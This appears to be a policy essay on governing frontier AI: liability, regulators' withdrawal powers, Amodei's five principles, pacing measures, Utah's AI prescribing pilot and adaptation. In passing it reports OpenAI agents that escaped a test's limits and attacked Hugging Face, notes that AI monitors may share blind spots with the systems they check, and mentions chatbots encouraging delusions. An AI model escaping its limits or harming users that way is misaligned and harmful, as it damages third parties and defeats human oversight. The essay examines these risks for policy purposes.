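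American plaintiffs rely on ordinary negligence and product liability law, which some companies want Congress to limit. Amodei opposes such limits. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that following safety rules should not protect a company from liability, but that liability alone is not enough. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, agrees on both points.

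Liability deters small disasters better than enormous ones, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only about a tenth of what prevention would be worth to everyone.

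Insurers could add pressure by charging careless developers more, but they need records of past losses to set a price. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Better incident reports would also help insurers price these risks.

### Competition

Competition usually weakens the motive to be careful, as it has with social media, but Amodei believes it can also strengthen that motive. When new employees chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become more interested in copying the practice.

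Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This is mildly encouraging because investors did not obviously punish the delay, though share prices move for many reasons.

Competition can also keep measurements from being published. Anthropic withheld METR's evidence partly because publishing it could speed up rivals, an outcome that advocates of slower progress would also dislike. Giving regulators confidential access would avoid that problem, but few have a right to it.

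### Lost jobs and skills

Nobody can sue an AI developer for reducing an employer's need for translators. The developer has done nothing unlawful, and no court could determine which of many companies and technologies caused a particular person to lose a job. Millions of people bear such losses and have no legal claim against anyone.

Governments would therefore have to measure such losses and decide who pays for them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asks governments to collect better data on job losses, since they have records that companies lack. He also proposes wage insurance, which pays people who have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, he would fund long-term income support by taxing AI companies or raising capital gains tax. These payments and incentives would compensate people or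 slow the change, but compensation alone would not correct the harm.

The loss of skills is even harder to notice, because people can do the work well as long as the AI system is available. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before they started using AI. The study was not a randomized experiment, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But without the study, the hospitals would have had little reason to check, and patients would not have known that their growths had been missed.

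### Who can order a model withdrawn

No US federal agency has clear power to take an AI model off the market because it is dangerous. State attorneys general can ask a court to stop a deceptive or harmful practice, as they have done with OpenAI. California's new law punishes developers who fail to report incidents or publish their safety plans, but does not let officials block a release. In New York, a new office and the attorney general will share enforcement, according to Davis Polk. Congress could remove some of the states' powers, as it has with other products. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

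Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require developers of general-purpose AI models to restrict, withdraw or recall those models, and to fine the developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. It has not yet shown how readily it will use this power. Its investigation of Grok under a different law has been open since January.

In China, a company must register a chatbot and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public, and regulators can suspend the service. This is closer to the American rule that kept thalidomide out of pharmacies, which required a company to show that its drug was safe before selling it. But the Chinese assessments mostly check for political and other forbidden content, so passing one is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe in other ways.

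These powers mostly concern products that companies offer to the public, so models that developers use only internally largely fall outside them. Some of the most serious risks could begin with those models. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped the limits of a test, according to a letter from a second Commons committee (House of Commons, 2026). The committee asked the British government what reporting rules cover such incidents and whether voluntary commitments are still enough.

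Amodei's proposals have moved toward closing this gap. In June he wanted the US government to be able to block a model's release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe airplane. By November he also wanted it to be able to block internal use and training. But the June plan limited the power to risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make those three worse, so a regulator still could not use it to withdraw a chatbot for encouraging delusions.

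### The five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for American legislation. Three of them would mainly improve measurement, and the other two would buy time.

| Principle | What it would require | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Measurement |
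| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models | Measurement |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders get roughly the same access as employees | Measurement |
| Speed limit | Developers wait, at first for 60–90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | Time |
| Pacing the frontier | Models above certain capability levels stay blocked until safety and security catch up | Time and authority |

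The speed limit is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. The limit resembles the adaptive one that Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because a government agency could lengthen the wait as it learned more.

Neither of the two time-buying principles would work without the other three. To enforce a 60-day wait, someone outside the company has to determine that a new model is much more capable than the last one and that researchers are not already using it. Larsen and Dean, of the AI Futures Project, make measurement the first step of their plan in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). Companies would log how they use all their computing power, and independent auditors would check the totals. Companies would then limit the share they use to make models more capable.

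Larsen and Dean's plan is an example of what Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls an input limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes three kinds of pacing:

- Input limits reduce the computing power or other resources that go into AI development.
- Safety gates stop development until a system meets a standard.
- Speed limits allow only a certain amount of progress in a given time.

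He thinks a lasting policy would need all three in sequence. He also warns against confusing pacing with safety legislation. Someone might oppose detailed safety rules and still want slower progress, for example to give people defending computer networks time to prepare for one model before the next arrives.

### How much time the current measures buy

Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

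Lifland estimates that the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5–7% of its length, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so most of their progress continues. Security staff who use the delay well still get six weeks of extra work done before training starts, even if the most dangerous systems arrive almost as soon.

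Anthropic is also trying a shorter version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on more capable models.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

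These are Lifland's median estimates. He assumes the waits continue throughout the period of rapid progress, and he describes the figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a stricter measure, limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power from January 2027, would gain about a year.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. Even if there are six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely dangerous, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add up to only 84 days. He compares AI development to driving toward the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where slowing down is no substitute for stopping.

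### The case against pacing

Slowing AI development delays benefits as well as harms. Peltzman raised the same objection to strict drug rules. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers cured a few years later, and he expects AI to speed up medicine greatly. A limit on computing power slows both useful and dangerous research, whereas a safety test can single out the dangerous systems.

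Some forms of pacing would be easy to evade. Leicht thinks companies could game input limits, and Larsen and Dean admit they cannot precisely define research that makes models more capable. A company could label an experiment as safety work, then use the results to build a stronger product.

Slowing the leading developers also does not stop the others, whose number is growing. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) notes that training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and that another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price two years later. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Controls on a fixed level of capability would eventually have to cover small companies and perhaps individuals.

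China makes this objection more serious. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland accepts that America's lead over China is much shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires, and concludes that the two countries need an agreement. Leicht thinks the lead is long enough for Congress to slow American companies somewhat without an agreement. All three positions allow a delay of a few months, but only an agreement would make a delay of many years realistic.

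Rules can also come too early. Amodei argues that detailed legislation in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the main dangers, because nobody yet knew what form they would take. Leicht now sees a risk in waiting, because if politicians become frightened before anyone has designed a workable form of pacing, they may simply shut down a laboratory or ban new models.

The objections to slowing AI development are strongest when slowing down is the whole policy. Most of them are weaker against a short delay for a specific purpose, such as letting evaluators finish testing a model. They hardly apply to incident reports and outside testing, which a country could introduce without slowing anyone down much.

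### Utah's prescribing pilot

A regulator can also link the speed of adoption to the checks that have been done. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the stages in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026):

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
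2. Physicians review the decisions afterwards until the 500th patient.
3. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

The AI system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should be mild and easy to reverse.

With more patients, the reviewers can detect rarer mistakes. If the system made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, the reviewers would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such mistake in the first 100 patients. After 500 patients, they would have the same chance of seeing a mistake that affects 0.6%. They would probably still miss one that affects one patient in 10,000, and they might never see a side effect that takes years to appear.

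Utah's approach provides much of what was missing in the slow historical cases. Physicians look for mistakes from the first day and can trace each one to a particular decision. During the first stage, they can also stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. The reviews would do little good if physicians approved everything automatically, the danger that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but a limit of 100 patients makes careful attention realistic.

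The approach would be hard to apply to a general-purpose chatbot. Doctors can usually agree on whether an acne prescription was right, but there is no comparable way to grade millions of private conversations on subjects as different as homework and grief.

### Adapting to AI that nobody can withdraw

People can sometimes reduce a harm without changing the technology. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation, and give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords. A company can respond at three points:

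- **Avoidance** makes the attack harder to attempt, for example by keeping employees' contact details private.
- **Defense** makes it less likely to succeed, through staff training or software that flags suspicious messages.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards, such as by planting false documents among the real ones so that a thief cannot tell which to trust.

Adaptation is especially important for downloaded models, which no regulator can recall. It is also one of the better uses of a delay, because it takes time to organize. But it can shift the work of preventing harm from the companies that profit from AI to schools, hospitals and small businesses, which may have a strong motive to adapt but little money for it.

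### Whether AI leaves time for correction

Apart from thalidomide, the fastest government correction in the historical cases took about a year. If AI systems soon automate the research that improves them, several generations of models may appear within a year. Leicht points out that a regulator who relies on quarterly reports could miss a great deal between reports. And if people completely lost control of a powerful system, nobody might be left who could correct anything.

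For harms like that, authorities must be able to refuse a system before anyone uses it, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide. A short delay helps most when they have almost finished preparing. Suppose a dangerous model will arrive in ten months. If a government needs twelve months to set up mandatory testing, a three-month delay is enough. If it needs five years because nobody has passed a law, three months will make almost no difference.

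AI may also help people find harms faster. METR used Anthropic's models, which the company provided for free, mostly to analyze data for its assessment. Larsen and Dean want AI to help classify the huge number of tasks that run on a company's computers. A similar system could search millions of conversations for signs that a chatbot was encouraging delusions. People couldn't read that many conversations, and the contents are too private to share with many readers.

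An AI system used this way may overlook faults it shares with the system it is checking, and human experts will find it harder to notice this as AI systems do more of the research. AI also speeds up detection and attribution much more than the other steps. METR had finished its analysis by November, but Parliament still cannot read most of the evidence, because the company that owns it has reasons to keep it secret and no law requires the company to hand it over.
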